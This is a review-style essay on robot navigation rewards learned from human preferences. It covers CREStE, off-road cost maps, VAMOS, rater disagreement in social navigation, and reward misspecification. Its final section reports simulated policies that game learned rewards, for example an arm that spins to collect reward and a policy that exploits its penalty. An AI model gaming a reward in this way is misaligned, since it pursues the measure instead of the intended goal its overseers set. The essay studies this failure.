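Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues used people's choices to train a reward in *CREStE* (2025). Their system first turns a camera image and LiDAR readings into an overhead map of the surrounding ground, divided into squares. Each square holds a list of numbers describing fixed objects, moving objects and the height of the ground. The mapping network learns these descriptions using two large image models, DINOv2 and SAM 2, so nobody has to list every kind of terrain in advance. A much smaller network then converts the map into a reward for each square.

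Training the reward network takes three steps:

1. The program fits a reward to recorded drives by inverse reinforcement learning.
2. It plans paths with that reward and finds the scenes where they differ from the driver's. For each of these scenes, it moves a few points on the driver's path at random and plans new paths through them. A person looks at the image and marks the paths that the robot shouldn't take.
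3. The program trains the reward again, using both the drives and the marked paths. It repeats the second and third steps until the reward matches the person's preferences.

If J is the total reward along a path, the network in the third step tries to increase

J(driver's path) − ½ · J(marked path) − ½ · J(planner's path)

while the planner keeps looking for the path with the highest reward.

Suppose the driver uses a crosswalk, and someone marks a path that crosses the road a few metres away. Both paths cover six squares. Let c be the reward for a crosswalk square and r the reward for a road square. Once the planner also uses the crosswalk, training on demonstrations alone compares 6c with 6c. The difference is zero, so the network has no reason to lower r, even if the road scores almost as well as the crosswalk. With the marked path, the quantity becomes

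6c − ½ · 6r − ½ · 6c = 3(c − r)

and the network can increase it by making the road score worse. This should help at a new site, where a narrow gap between c and r could easily tip the wrong way.

### New sites for CREStE

The researchers trained the system on three hours of driving and tested it on a wheeled Jackal. At five sites, each method made two runs of about 100 m. An operator took over when the robot was about to do something unwanted, such as leaving the pavement or ignoring a crosswalk. The table gives interventions per 100 m:

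| Site | Geometry only | CREStE without marked paths | CREStE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock North (in the training data) | 11.21 | 9.20 | **4.60** |
| Woolridge Square (in the training data) | 9.50 | 6.12 | **0.00** |
| Sherlock South (new) | 7.80 | 2.41 | **0.86** |
| Trader Joe's (new) | 12.05 | 10.49 | **3.73** |
| Hemphill Park (new) | 13.21 | 8.57 | **0.00** |

The geometry-only planner scores paths by the shape of the surroundings and learns nothing, so its intervention count is a rough measure of how hard each site is. It averaged 10.4 interventions at the known sites and 11.0 at the new ones. CREStE averaged 2.3 and 1.5, so there is no sign that its reward worked less well at new sites. But the samples are small, and a rate of 0.86 over two 100 m runs means only about two interventions.

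The middle column provides the best evidence that people's choices helped, because only the reward training differs between the two versions of CREStE. The marked paths reduced the average intervention rate by 70% at the known sites and by 79% at the new ones. (Zhang and colleagues give 69% for the new sites, which doesn't match their table.)

At a fourth new site, the Blanton Museum, the team made five runs with each of several sensor arrangements. CREStE needed 0.76 interventions per 100 m with a camera and LiDAR, 1.07 with a stereo camera, and 1.38 with a single ordinary camera. The rates varied too much between runs to rank the arrangements clearly, but the system evidently didn't depend on LiDAR.

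CREStE also completed a 1.9 km urban trail that was new to it, with one intervention. The strongest competing method, PACER+G, which combines learned terrain preferences with obstacle costs, needed 48 interventions in 1,345 m before it ran out of time. The researchers had to rebuild the terrain part, PACER, because no code was available, and this may have put PACER+G at a disadvantage.

One intervention on one run is too little data to estimate the long-term rate well. If interventions occur independently, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 340 m to one every 76 km. The trail also seems to have been easier than the short courses. PACER+G needed 3.6 interventions per 100 m there, compared with an average of 11.7 at the three new sites in the table.

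The learned reward was only part of what guided the robot at these sites. All the methods used the same obstacle-avoidance module, and CREStE added a hand-written cost for distance to the next waypoint. The researchers tuned the weight of this cost to a tenth of the learned one's. They warn that a fixed weighting could cause problems where GPS guidance is unreliable, so a weight tuned on one street may need retuning on another even if the learned reward transfers.

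### Off-road driving

Off road, a robot has no pavement or crosswalk to follow, and tall grass can look like a solid obstacle in LiDAR data. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023), Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues learned cost maps from about an hour of human driving in a Yamaha all-terrain vehicle. They computed 12 features from LiDAR, such as slope and roughness, for each half-metre square of ground, and a neural network turned these features into a cost.

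The team trained 16 networks instead of one. The networks should agree on common terrain but may disagree on terrain that is rare in the recordings. A risk setting determines which predictions to average. Suppose 14 networks give a patch of tall grass a cost of 2, and two give it a cost of 10. The average of all 16 is 3. A cautious setting averages only the highest tenth of the predictions and gets 10, while a bold one averages only the lowest tenth and gets 2.

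This lets the vehicle detect unfamiliar ground, much as worst-case planning kept the simulated robot out of the lava. It works only if the networks disagree there, and because all 16 learned from the same recordings, they could all make the same mistake.

On about 15 minutes of separate drives, routes planned with the best learned cost map were 44% closer to the human routes than those planned with a baseline that treated tall objects as obstacles. The team then tested the baseline and three risk settings on a 1.6 km course near Pittsburgh. A safety driver took over if the vehicle was about to hit something or had missed a waypoint by more than 4 m.

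| Cost map | Interventions | Distance driven autonomously (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 | 1,465 | 3.21 |
| Learned, bold | 4 | 1,482 | 3.25 |
| Learned, average | **3** | 1,498 | 3.29 |
| Learned, cautious | 4 | 1,592 | 3.14 |

Triest and colleagues report 57% fewer interventions with the best of their three settings than with the baseline. The average reduction across all three settings is 48%. They report no repeated runs, and if two cost maps were equally good, interventions would split at least as unevenly as seven to three about a third of the time. The cautious setting did make the vehicle go around grass of moderate height, while the bold one made it cut through taller patches. The researchers consider choosing the right setting an open problem, and the choice probably depends on speed, surroundings and the operator's preferences.

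They don't say whether the training drives included the course, so the test could have been on new frames from a familiar site or at a new site. In *Velociraptor*, Triest and colleagues (2024) report beating several baselines at multiple off-road sites after training on about 40 minutes of expert driving. In *Annotation-Free Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation in Unstructured Environments*, Triest (2026) describes further tests in several environments on a full-scale all-terrain vehicle. Success at several sites with one kind of vehicle is good evidence that learned costs carry over between places, but it doesn't show whether a smaller or less powerful vehicle could use the same costs.

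### Why a new body is harder than a new place

A learned reward can fail at a new site because the training recordings contained nothing like that site. More varied recordings could solve this, since a single rule for scoring paths in images may be right at every site. But there may be no single rule that is right for two different robots. A gap between two posts can suit a narrow robot but not a wide one, and a reward that ignores the robot's body, like HALO's, must give the gap the same score for both.

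More labels wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the learned reward depends on the share of labels from each robot, not on whether a given robot fits. Suppose people always send the narrow robot through the gap and the wide one around it. If 90% of the labels concern the narrow robot, the Bradley-Terry model puts the reward for going through ln 9 ≈ 2.2 above the reward for going around, and the wide robot will try to squeeze through. If the labels are split evenly, the two routes get equal rewards, so the reward doesn't help either robot choose.

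Other parts of the robot's body matter too. A car-like robot, for example, can't follow a tight curve that a Jackal can. Camera height also changes where things appear in the image. A point on the ground 3 m away appears 6° below the horizon from a height of 30 cm, and 18° below it from 1 m. That problem is easier to correct because the engineer can measure the camera's position. A reward computed on a map seen from above, as in CREStE, should also depend less on camera height than one computed directly from the image.

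A simple hand-written check may be enough to handle differences in robot width. The planner discards every path on which the robot's outline would touch an obstacle, and the learned reward ranks the rest. The check doesn't help with stairs, slopes or loose gravel, where whether a robot can cross depends on its wheels or legs and its control software.

An engineer could instead give the reward network the robot's dimensions as an extra input, but training it would then require recordings from many different robots. SCAND has only two, so if people chose different routes for the two robots, training couldn't separate the effects of width, height and legs.

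### Separating preference from ability

*VAMOS* (Guaman Castro, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem between two models. The first is a planner shared by all robots, which takes a camera image and a goal and draws several candidate paths on the image. It is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, and the team fine-tuned it on 29.8 hours of driving by three kinds of robot. The second, smaller model estimates whether a particular robot can follow each path. It is called an *affordance model* because it describes what the surroundings allow the robot to do.

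The affordance model learns from simulated trials in which a robot tries to cross a spot on randomly generated terrain in one of eight directions. It learns to predict the chance of success from the heights of the surrounding ground. A new robot therefore needs new simulated trials but no new human labels.

A path's score is the lowest chance of success at any point along it. If 19 points have a chance of 0.99 and one, at the foot of a staircase, has 0.05, the path scores 0.05. If the score were an average, the path would get 0.94 and a wheeled robot would drive into the stairs.

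The researchers tested this design where a staircase and a ramp led side by side to a raised floor. Spot could use either, but the Hound, a small wheeled robot, could use only the ramp. Each robot made ten runs with the affordance model and ten without it:

| Robot | Affordance model | Chose stairs | Chose ramp | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | No | 4 | 6 | 100% |
| Spot | Yes | 8 | 2 | 100% |
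| Hound | No | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Hound | Yes | 1 | 9 | **90%** |

ViPlanner, a learned planner without a model of the Hound's abilities, succeeded on every run with Spot and on none with the Hound. The Hound's improvement from six successes to nine is in the expected direction, but ten runs are too few to rule out luck, since a gap that large would appear about 30% of the time if the affordance model made no difference.

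The test also changed less than it might seem, because neither the site nor the Hound's camera was new to the planner. Before the test, the team took 50 pictures of this staircase and ramp from each robot, drew a path up both in every picture, and fine-tuned the planner on them. They did this so that the planner would offer both routes, which makes sense for testing how the affordance model chooses between them.

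Guaman Castro and colleagues tested new places separately, running Spot on six indoor and outdoor courses. VAMOS succeeded in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 20 for ViPlanner and 16 for a conventional navigation system. In another test, the affordance model raised Spot's success from two runs in ten to six in ten by rejecting paths that led through obstacles, so modelling what the robot can do helps even when the robot hasn't changed.

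Running the trials in simulation reintroduces the sim-to-real gap. The team had to train a substitute for Spot's built-in walking software, so Spot's affordance model describes a robot that walks somewhat differently from the real one. The model also uses only the shape of the ground, so it can't distinguish dry concrete from ice of the same shape.

VAMOS doesn't show that a reward learned from human preferences transfers between robots. Its planner mainly imitates recorded drives, and where the training data includes rankings of alternative paths, a language model supplied them. The same division would work with a learned reward, but the way the two scores are combined matters. VAMOS favours the path that the robot is most likely to complete. In this invented example, a robot has three ways to reach a raised entrance:

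| Route | Learned reward | Chance that a legged robot can follow it | Chance that a wheeled robot can follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, between people sitting on them | −1 | **0.98** | 0.02 |
| Ramp | **2** | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Planted bank beside the ramp | 0 | 0.96 | **0.95** |

If each robot takes the route with the highest chance of success, the legged robot climbs between the people and the wheeled robot drives over the plants. If the planner instead discards routes with a chance of success below 0.9 and then picks the one with the highest learned reward, both robots use the ramp. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and 0.9 allows up to one failure in ten, which would be far too risky on stairs.

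Even this arrangement assumes that people would rank the routes the same way for every robot able to follow them. Zhang and colleagues note that an operator's true cost often depends on the robot's body. People might not mind a knee-high robot passing 50 cm away at walking pace but object if a 100 kg robot did the same. Both robots can make the pass, so an affordance model would class it as feasible for both. Researchers could measure this effect by showing people the same scene and paths with different robots drawn in and checking whether their rankings change.

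## How far do people agree about good robot behaviour?

People could disagree about a robot passing someone at 50 cm even if the robot, place and path were the same. Tsoi, Romero and Vázquez (2024), in *How Do Robot Experts Measure the Success of Social Robot Navigation?*, interviewed experts from industry and universities and found that avoiding collisions was the only measure they all considered important. Such disagreement matters for learned rewards because a network trained on conflicting scores learns to predict a score between them. If half the raters give a path 0.2 out of 1 and the other half give it 0.8, the network learns to predict about 0.5, even though no rater gave that score.

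### From 49 raters to 22

Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, collected people's scores for whole robot trips and trained a network, SN26, to predict them. They intended SN26 mainly for comparing navigation systems, but an engineer could also use it as a reward.

The dataset contains 182 real trajectories, 4,245 simulated ones, and variants made by removing walls from some scenes. The simulated trajectories include dangerous driving that would be unethical to stage with people. Raters watched a short overhead video of each trip, read a sentence about the robot's job, and moved a slider from 0 ("extremely bad") to 1 ("extremely good"). The software chose the jobs at random, so the same path could be paired with an urgent errand or a routine one.

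In total, 49 people scored 6,481 trajectories. Each survey included 15 control questions, five of which appeared twice. The researchers dropped everyone who had skipped a control question, which left 34 people, and checked the rest with a version of *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

Identical scores give a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. With only five repeated questions, a single slip has a large effect on kappa. Suppose someone rates five videos 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, then rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1 the second time. The average squared difference is 16/5 = 3.2, and the average expected by chance is 4, so κ = 1 − 3.2/4 = 0.2.

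Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues therefore set a low threshold of 0.1 for raters' agreement with themselves, and eight people fell below it. Six fell below the second threshold, 0.2 for agreement with the group's average. After these checks, 22 raters and 4,402 scored trajectories remained.

Only 12 people were removed at this stage, so two of them presumably failed both checks. If so, four raters were consistent enough with themselves but were removed because they disagreed with the group. Raters who contradict their own answers are probably careless or unsure, but those who reliably dislike paths that others accept may just have different preferences. Removing them leaves a group that agrees more than people in general do.

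### How well SN26 predicts the scores

SN26 processes a trip step by step, using data such as the robot's speed, its distance from people and whether it has hit anything. It also uses ten numbers that describe the job, such as its urgency and how far the robot should stay from people. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced these numbers from the sentence that raters had read.

The table shows how closely SN26 and some hand-written measures followed people's scores on 211 trajectories held back from training. The Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relationship, and the Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores.

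| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| SN26 | **0.80** | **0.68** |
| Most people within 40 cm at once | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Closest distance to a person | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Path efficiency | 0.11 | 0.05 |

No hand-written measure had a correlation with people's opinions above 0.42 in absolute value. Path efficiency, which the SPL score also rewards, had almost no correlation with them.

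The comparison favours SN26 because it combines many measures, including most of those in the table, while each rival is a single measure. If four measures were unrelated to one another and each had a correlation of 0.4 with the scores, the best weighted sum of them would have a correlation of √(4 · 0.4²) = 0.8, the same as SN26. Real measures overlap, since a robot that hits someone has also come within 40 cm, so a weighted sum would probably do worse. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues don't report results for a weighted sum, so it is unclear how much the neural network added.

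SN26's predictions differed from individual scores in the test set by 0.16 on average, but from the raters' average scores on the control questions by only 0.053. It hadn't trained on either set. The gap can be used to estimate how much people disagree. The mean squared error was 0.0457 for the test scores and 0.0053 for the control averages. If SN26 predicts the average opinion equally well in both cases, the difference of about 0.04 comes from individual raters, and a typical rater differs from the average by √0.04 = 0.2. That is a fifth of the whole scale, even though the dissenting raters had already been removed. The estimate is rough because there were only 15 control questions, and they may have been easier to judge.

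The robot's job seems to affect the scores in sensible ways. For a robot fetching a fire extinguisher, SN26 gave the slowest trips almost no points. For one carrying samples of a deadly virus, it gave lower scores for high speed and close passes. But nobody rated these particular trips, and one of the ten numbers from Claude is how far the job would justify bumping into a person, so the scores may partly reflect the language model's judgement rather than people's.

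The scope is also narrow, because all the trips took place in indoor areas with sides of 6–10 m and the robot only had to reach a destination, never guide or follow anyone. The researchers haven't trained a policy on SN26, so how well it works as a reward is unknown. It scores a whole trip, so a local planner, which plans only a second or two ahead, couldn't use it directly.

### Watching a robot and meeting one

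A rater watching a scene from above can miss what matters to the people in it. In one test described in *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022), a robot came round a blind corner and touched a participant's foot. An outside observer would hardly have noticed, but the participant's ratings were clearly negative. A reward trained on the observer's label would not have penalised the contact.

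Agrawal, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Point of View*, tested the effect of the viewpoint directly. In virtual reality (VR), 24 people watched a robot drive past two groups of pedestrians. They saw the same paths from above, through the eyes of the pedestrian closest to the robot, and through the eyes of one farther away. DWA produced one path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning produced the other. Participants rated how sociable and how disturbing the robot was on seven-point scales:

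| Viewpoint | Disturbing: DWA | Disturbing: trained policy | Sociable: DWA | Sociable: trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From above | 2.39 | 2.31 | 3.90 | 3.99 |
| Nearest pedestrian (0.95 m) | 2.80 | 2.51 | 3.15 | 3.50 |
| Farther pedestrian (2.53 m) | 2.29 | 1.92 | 3.96 | 4.00 |

The robot was significantly more disturbing to the nearest pedestrian than to someone watching from above, but its sociability did not differ significantly between the two views.

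The difference in ratings between the two paths may matter more for reward learning. Seen from above, they scored almost the same for sociability, 3.90 and 3.99. The nearest pedestrian rated the trained policy, which moved aside earlier, 0.35 points higher. If people had compared the paths from above, their answers could have been close to random, and a reward fitted to those answers would have contained little information about moving aside early. The 0.35-point difference needs to be replicated, because Agrawal and colleagues didn't correct that test for multiple comparisons.

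Having the robot nod its head as it approached raised its sociability score for the nearest pedestrian from 3.50 to 4.48, but did not make it significantly less disturbing. A reward based only on the robot's path can't account for a nod.

All of this happened in VR. Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024) used a physical robot as well as a simulated one in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*. They divided 160 people into four equal groups. One group followed a robot around a laboratory and then worked with it on a task about paintings. Another did the same through an avatar in a simulated copy of the room. The other two groups watched videos of these sessions.

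Most of the differences between people who took part and people who watched were small, and neither group consistently gave higher ratings. On the following task, people who watched the real robot on video rated its competence at 5.05 out of 7, while people who had followed it gave 4.65. On the painting task, people who took part gave higher ratings than people who watched, 5.56 against 5.20, averaged over the real and simulated rooms. An engineer therefore can't correct video ratings by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Discomfort ratings did not differ significantly. Tsoi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people judged an approaching robot similarly on video and in person.

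The study's groups saw different things and were also recruited differently. The people who met the real robot responded to flyers or word of mouth, while the rest came from an online platform. The videos showed the participant's own viewpoint, so the study doesn't show how well ratings of overhead views match ratings made in person.

The choice of display can also affect the robot's behaviour. de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, collected 2,325 comparisons of robot behaviour in VR and on flat screens. The display affected the consistency of people's answers and the policies trained on those answers.

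Researchers could ask people who have just encountered a robot to rate it, then train a model to predict future ratings. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) describes a dataset of this kind, SEAN Together, in which people followed a robot guide through a virtual warehouse and rated it. The robot's path and surroundings were enough to predict how competent people thought it was. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) also uses such predictions to suggest better behaviour. It reports an 83% improvement in perceived competence in cases where the robot had seemed incompetent.

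### Fitting one person's preferences

Some disagreement remains even when everyone sees the same thing from the same place. Before their VR test, Agrawal and colleagues asked participants how they felt about robots. Anxiety about interacting with robots accounted for 39% of the variation between people in sociability ratings. More careful labelling wouldn't remove that difference, because it comes from the raters themselves.

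A robot could use different reward weights for different people, but training a new policy for each person would be slow. Researchers can instead train one policy on many combinations of weights and give it the current weights as an input. Changing the weights then immediately changes how the robot drives.

Dance and Choi (2020), at NAVER LABS Europe, used people's preferences to tune a robot that serves drinks in a café. Its policy takes seven numbers. Four limit the robot's speed and acceleration, and three set how strongly the reward discourages emergency stops and rushing at others. Five people answered 20 comparisons each, and a program used the Bradley-Terry model to find the settings they were most likely to prefer. The program chose each new pair partly according to the remaining uncertainty in its estimates.

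The same five people then compared videos of the robot using the chosen settings with videos of it using random settings from a range that an expert considered reasonable. They preferred the chosen settings in 28 of 30 pairs. Since those settings came from their pooled answers, this suggests that the five broadly agreed about how the robot should serve drinks. But random settings are a weak comparison, and the method adapted the robot to the café rather than to each person. Dance and Choi leave differences between people for later work.

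In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues addressed individual preferences more directly, using simulated houses. Their robot looks for an object while balancing five aims, including speed, safety and exploring the house. A parent with a sleeping child might put most of the weight on safety, and someone in a hurry might put all of it on speed. The weights can affect whether the robot finds the object. It succeeded in 60% of trials with equal weights, and in 50% when safety was weighted four times as heavily as each other aim.

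The researchers tried to infer the weights from a demonstration, comparisons or a written instruction. Comparisons worked best when people chose between two pairs of paths instead of two single paths, because each pair showed the effect of its weights more clearly. After 25 such choices, the inferred weights had a similarity of 0.935 to weights chosen by experts, on a scale where 1 means the same proportions.

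The resulting behaviour was less impressive than that figure. Five participants read a scenario and chose between a path generated for it and one generated for a different scenario. They picked the intended path 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had set the five scenarios, so the test doesn't show whether the robot could satisfy the participants' own preferences.

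Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, help to explain how similar weights can produce disappointing behaviour. They studied the measures that researchers use when a program stands in for the human user, so that the true weights are known. In one example, the simulated user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. One estimate of these weights is 0.4 and 0.6, and another is 0.6 and 0.4. Both have a similarity of 0.98 to the truth:

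| Reward by the user's own weights | First destination | Second destination |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible path | −5.84 | −3.39 |
| Path from weights 0.4 and 0.6 | −5.92 | −3.56 |
| Path from weights 0.6 and 0.4 | −6.36 | −3.39 |

The first estimate is better for one destination and the second for the other. A small change in the weights may leave the robot's path unchanged or switch it to a very different one, and the similarity score can't be used to predict which will happen. In a larger simulation with randomly generated navigation problems, the quality of an estimate in one problem correlated with its quality in another at only 0.44 on average, so a robot that has learned someone's preferences in the kitchen may still get them wrong in the hallway. Wilde and Alonso-Mora used no human raters, so their results concern the measures and not how real people answer.

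de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024), in *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation with Demonstrations*, tested adjustable weights on two real robots. Their policy balances keeping away from a person, saving time and imitating a demonstrated style of driving. In simulation it reached the goal in every trial across the whole range of weights. With all the weight on distance, it passed the person at 1.18 m on average, compared with 0.64 m for a policy trained without these three terms. It made room for the person partly by driving closer to obstacles. The behaviour also changed with the weights on both real robots, one of which had played no part in training.

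No users took part in the experiment. The demonstrations came from a script that drove the robot up to the person and then in a circle around them, and the researchers set the weights themselves. The results show that a robot can follow a stated preference without retraining, but not that people can state their preferences this way or would like the result.

### Whose judgement counts?

The person who sets a delivery robot's weights will usually be its operator or customer, while the person it brushes past is someone else. De Heuvel and colleagues' design offers passers-by some protection, because the user can't change the weights for reaching the goal and avoiding collisions. The protection is only as good as those fixed numbers. The robot gets 125 points per metre of progress and loses 1,000 for a collision. If it might crash halfway through an 8 m trip, and the adjustable terms are left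 out, setting off scores higher than staying put whenever

1,000p − 500(1 − p) > 0, so p > 1/3

where p is the chance of arriving safely. The fixed part of the reward would accept a 66% risk of collision, whatever the passer-by thought of it.

Even after both groups have been asked, someone has to decide how to combine their answers, and that decision can change the robot's route. In the hospital hall, anyone whose weight on closeness is above 1 prefers the 12 m detour to the direct route past a person. Suppose six people waiting for deliveries have a weight of 0.5 and four people standing in the hall have a weight of 2. A robot that uses the average weight, 1.1, takes the detour. If the ten people vote on the routes instead, the direct route wins by six to four. More data from the same people wouldn't show which rule is fairer.

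Most of the labels used to learn rewards come from annotators or operators, not from people waiting for a delivery or standing in the robot's path. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) reports that some researchers consider ratings of robots in real settings the best evidence. Passers-by can provide such ratings. In a study cited by Agrawal and colleagues, Babel and colleagues ran a cleaning robot in a train station and asked pedestrians how much they trusted and accepted it. Such surveys reach people who never volunteered for a robot experiment, but they haven't yet compared different ways of driving.

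Studies can also leave out the people most affected by a robot's path. Tsoi and colleagues required everyone who met their real robot to be able to walk comfortably and stand for 20 to 30 minutes. This made sense for a task that involved following the robot on foot, but it would exclude many wheelchair users. On a pavement 1.5 m wide, a robot 60 cm wide leaves a gap of 90 cm. Someone on foot can walk through the gap or step off the kerb, but a wheelchair 70 cm wide has 10 cm to spare on each side, and its user may be unable to get down from the kerb.

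A small panel of raters can easily miss the point of view of wheelchair users. If one person in 50 uses a wheelchair, a random group of 22 raters will include no wheelchair users about 64% of the time. If the group does include one, and that person gives low scores to narrow gaps that everyone else accepts, a check for agreement with the group could remove their scores.

Opinions may also differ between countries. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues recorded where each rater lived and published the data, but they don't report whether scores varied by country. With 22 raters in total, most countries could have had only a few, which is too few to distinguish national customs from individual taste.

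## How can a learned reward go wrong?

A reward fitted to raters' answers could be misspecified even if every rater agreed. The labels cover a limited range of situations, and many different formulas can match all of them. The fitted formula may give its highest scores outside that range, where no labels constrain it, and training may steer the policy toward those situations.

### Features that accompany good behaviour

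Suppose all of a delivery robot's recordings end at the customer's door. A network could learn to reward either being close to the door or being far along the street. Both rewards might be −20 twenty metres before the door and 0 at the door. Twenty metres past it, the first is −20 again and the second is +20, so a policy trained on the second drives past the door.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this mistake in a simulated robot arm that feeds a person with a spoon. In the training data, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward moving the spoon in that direction, so the policy moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

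None of the tasks in the study involved navigation. The researchers took a well-trained policy for each task and mixed in random actions, which gave them 324 trajectories ranging from expert to hopeless. They compared every possible pair, 52,326 in all, and a program labelled each pair using the true reward. They then fitted a reward network to the labels and trained a new policy on it:

| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
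|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Even a small weight can add a large reward at extreme speeds. If each unit of speed adds 0.1 points, a speed of 5 in the training data adds only half a point, but a speed of 100 adds 10.

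To check whether the learned reward caused the bad behaviour, Tien and colleagues used it to score both spinning and the policy that reached the target. Spinning scored 45.0 and the other policy 3.4, so better policy training would not have helped. The labels came from the true reward, so they weren't the cause either. Consistent rule-made labels like SPLC's therefore don't prevent this problem.

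A learned reward can also go wrong because real labels contain mistakes. When artificial raters were slightly unreliable, the learned reward still predicted new comparisons accurately, but the policies trained on it got much worse. In one test, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, and people judging robots probably disagree far more often than that.

Hiding information from the reward network also hurt performance badly. In one version of the feeding task, the policy succeeded in 97.3% of trials when the network had data about the food and in 4.0% when it didn't. The arm still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. A navigation reward could fail similarly if raters watch camera video and the network gets only LiDAR data. The network might learn to reward slowing down at certain places without being able to detect the crosswalks that made slowing down sensible.

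The remedies had mixed results:

- Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. It didn't fix feeding, because there the network had misused the distance to the mouth, which it needed.
- Scratching improved a lot only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the arm had just scratched correctly. An engineer has to define such an input by hand.
- Penalising the policy for leaving the range of the training data made performance worse, because the policy found ways to exploit the penalty too.
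- Collecting new labels on the policy's own behaviour, in 50 rounds, left the success rate poor.

The last result is surprising, because Christiano and colleagues also labelled their policies' behaviour during training and nearly matched the true reward. Their labels covered each policy's behaviour from its first attempts, while Tien and colleagues added new labels to a large existing set, which may explain the difference. New labels also helped in navigation, where CREStE's marked paths came from scenes in which the planner and the driver disagreed, and reduced interventions by at least 70%.

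*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error *reward confusion* and compares it to a mistake in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right and agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin. Those agents had trained on the true reward, so even a perfect reward doesn't guarantee that the policy learns the intended goal.

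### A good policy beside a bad reward

When people label a policy's behaviour as it trains, they can correct the reward each time the policy exploits an error in it. This may produce a good policy but a reward that is reliable only for behaviour similar to that policy's. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested for this by freezing the learned reward and using it to train a new policy from scratch.

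The main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends mostly on its forward speed. A program answered 2,000 comparisons while the original policy trained for 1 million to 8 million steps. At each training length, the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. The original policies improved with longer training, but the new policies trained on the resulting rewards got worse.

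McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons from the longest training contained too much good running. The network could learn to distinguish good running from excellent running, but it had few examples of the stumbling that every new policy starts with. Tien and colleagues' results for a similar runner fit this explanation. Their data ranged from expert to random behaviour, and with 7,140 comparisons or more, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one. However, Tien and colleagues also used more comparisons than McKinney and colleagues, so the wider range may not be the only reason for the agreement.

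A learned reward can fail when a company reuses it on another robot. If the old robot's policy soon learned to stay on the pavement, most of the labels compare one pavement drive with another. The new robot's untrained policy will wander into roads and flower beds, where the reward is largely guesswork. In the HalfCheetah test, retraining failed even with the same body, task and learning algorithm. A wider robot would also face gaps it can't fit through. A local planner that always starts from a sensible route is less likely to reach places where the reward is unreliable.

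One proposed remedy is an *ensemble*, which averages the outputs of several reward networks. McKinney and colleagues tested it on a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. Some new policies earned almost nothing with a single reward network, but with the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the one trained alongside the reward.

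Averaging helps because separate networks tend to make different errors where there are no labels. Suppose staying in the inner room is worth 10, and a network's rewards for 200 unvisited squares are random errors with a typical size of 4. The highest of these errors will be about 11, so the policy leaves the room to reach that square. Averaging the rewards from five independent networks reduces the typical error to 4/√5 = 1.8 and the highest to about 5, so the policy stays in the room.

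Real networks trained on the same labels are less independent, so the benefit may be smaller. The only evidence for this remedy comes from the grid. McKinney and colleagues don't report whether an ensemble helped the runner, and they warn that what works in small experiments may not work in larger ones.

Retraining from scratch can reveal a bad reward that the original policy's success hides. It doesn't repair the reward, though, and someone still has to judge the new policy. The researchers could use the true reward to judge it, but a delivery company would need people to watch the robot.

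### Raters who overweight small risks

The model of how people choose can also be wrong. Most methods assume that people weigh uncertain outcomes by their probabilities. According to *cumulative prospect theory*, a model from behavioural economics, people give extra weight to losses and rare events. In the version used by Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, a gain of x feels like x^α, a loss of the same size feels like −λ · x^α, and an event with probability p gets the weight

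w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^γ)

With γ = 0.5, a 1% chance of a collision counts as e^(−√4.6), or about 12%.

Suppose arriving is worth 1, a collision −10 and staying put 0. At some collision risk p, a rater finds setting off as good as staying put. A learner that assumes the rater weights each outcome by its probability would infer a collision penalty of (1 − p)/p. The table applies the study's two risk-sensitive profiles to this example. "Typical" uses published estimates of human behaviour, and "strong" exaggerates them.

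| Rater | Risk at which both options feel equal | Penalty the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs risks by their probability | 9.1% | 10 |
| Typical risk sensitivity | 0.94% | About 105 |
| Strong risk sensitivity | 0.016% | About 6,100 |

One way to set the collision penalty is to ask people what risk of collision they would accept. Their answers depend both on how bad they think a collision would be and on their attitude to risk, and the learner can't separate the two without a model of that attitude.

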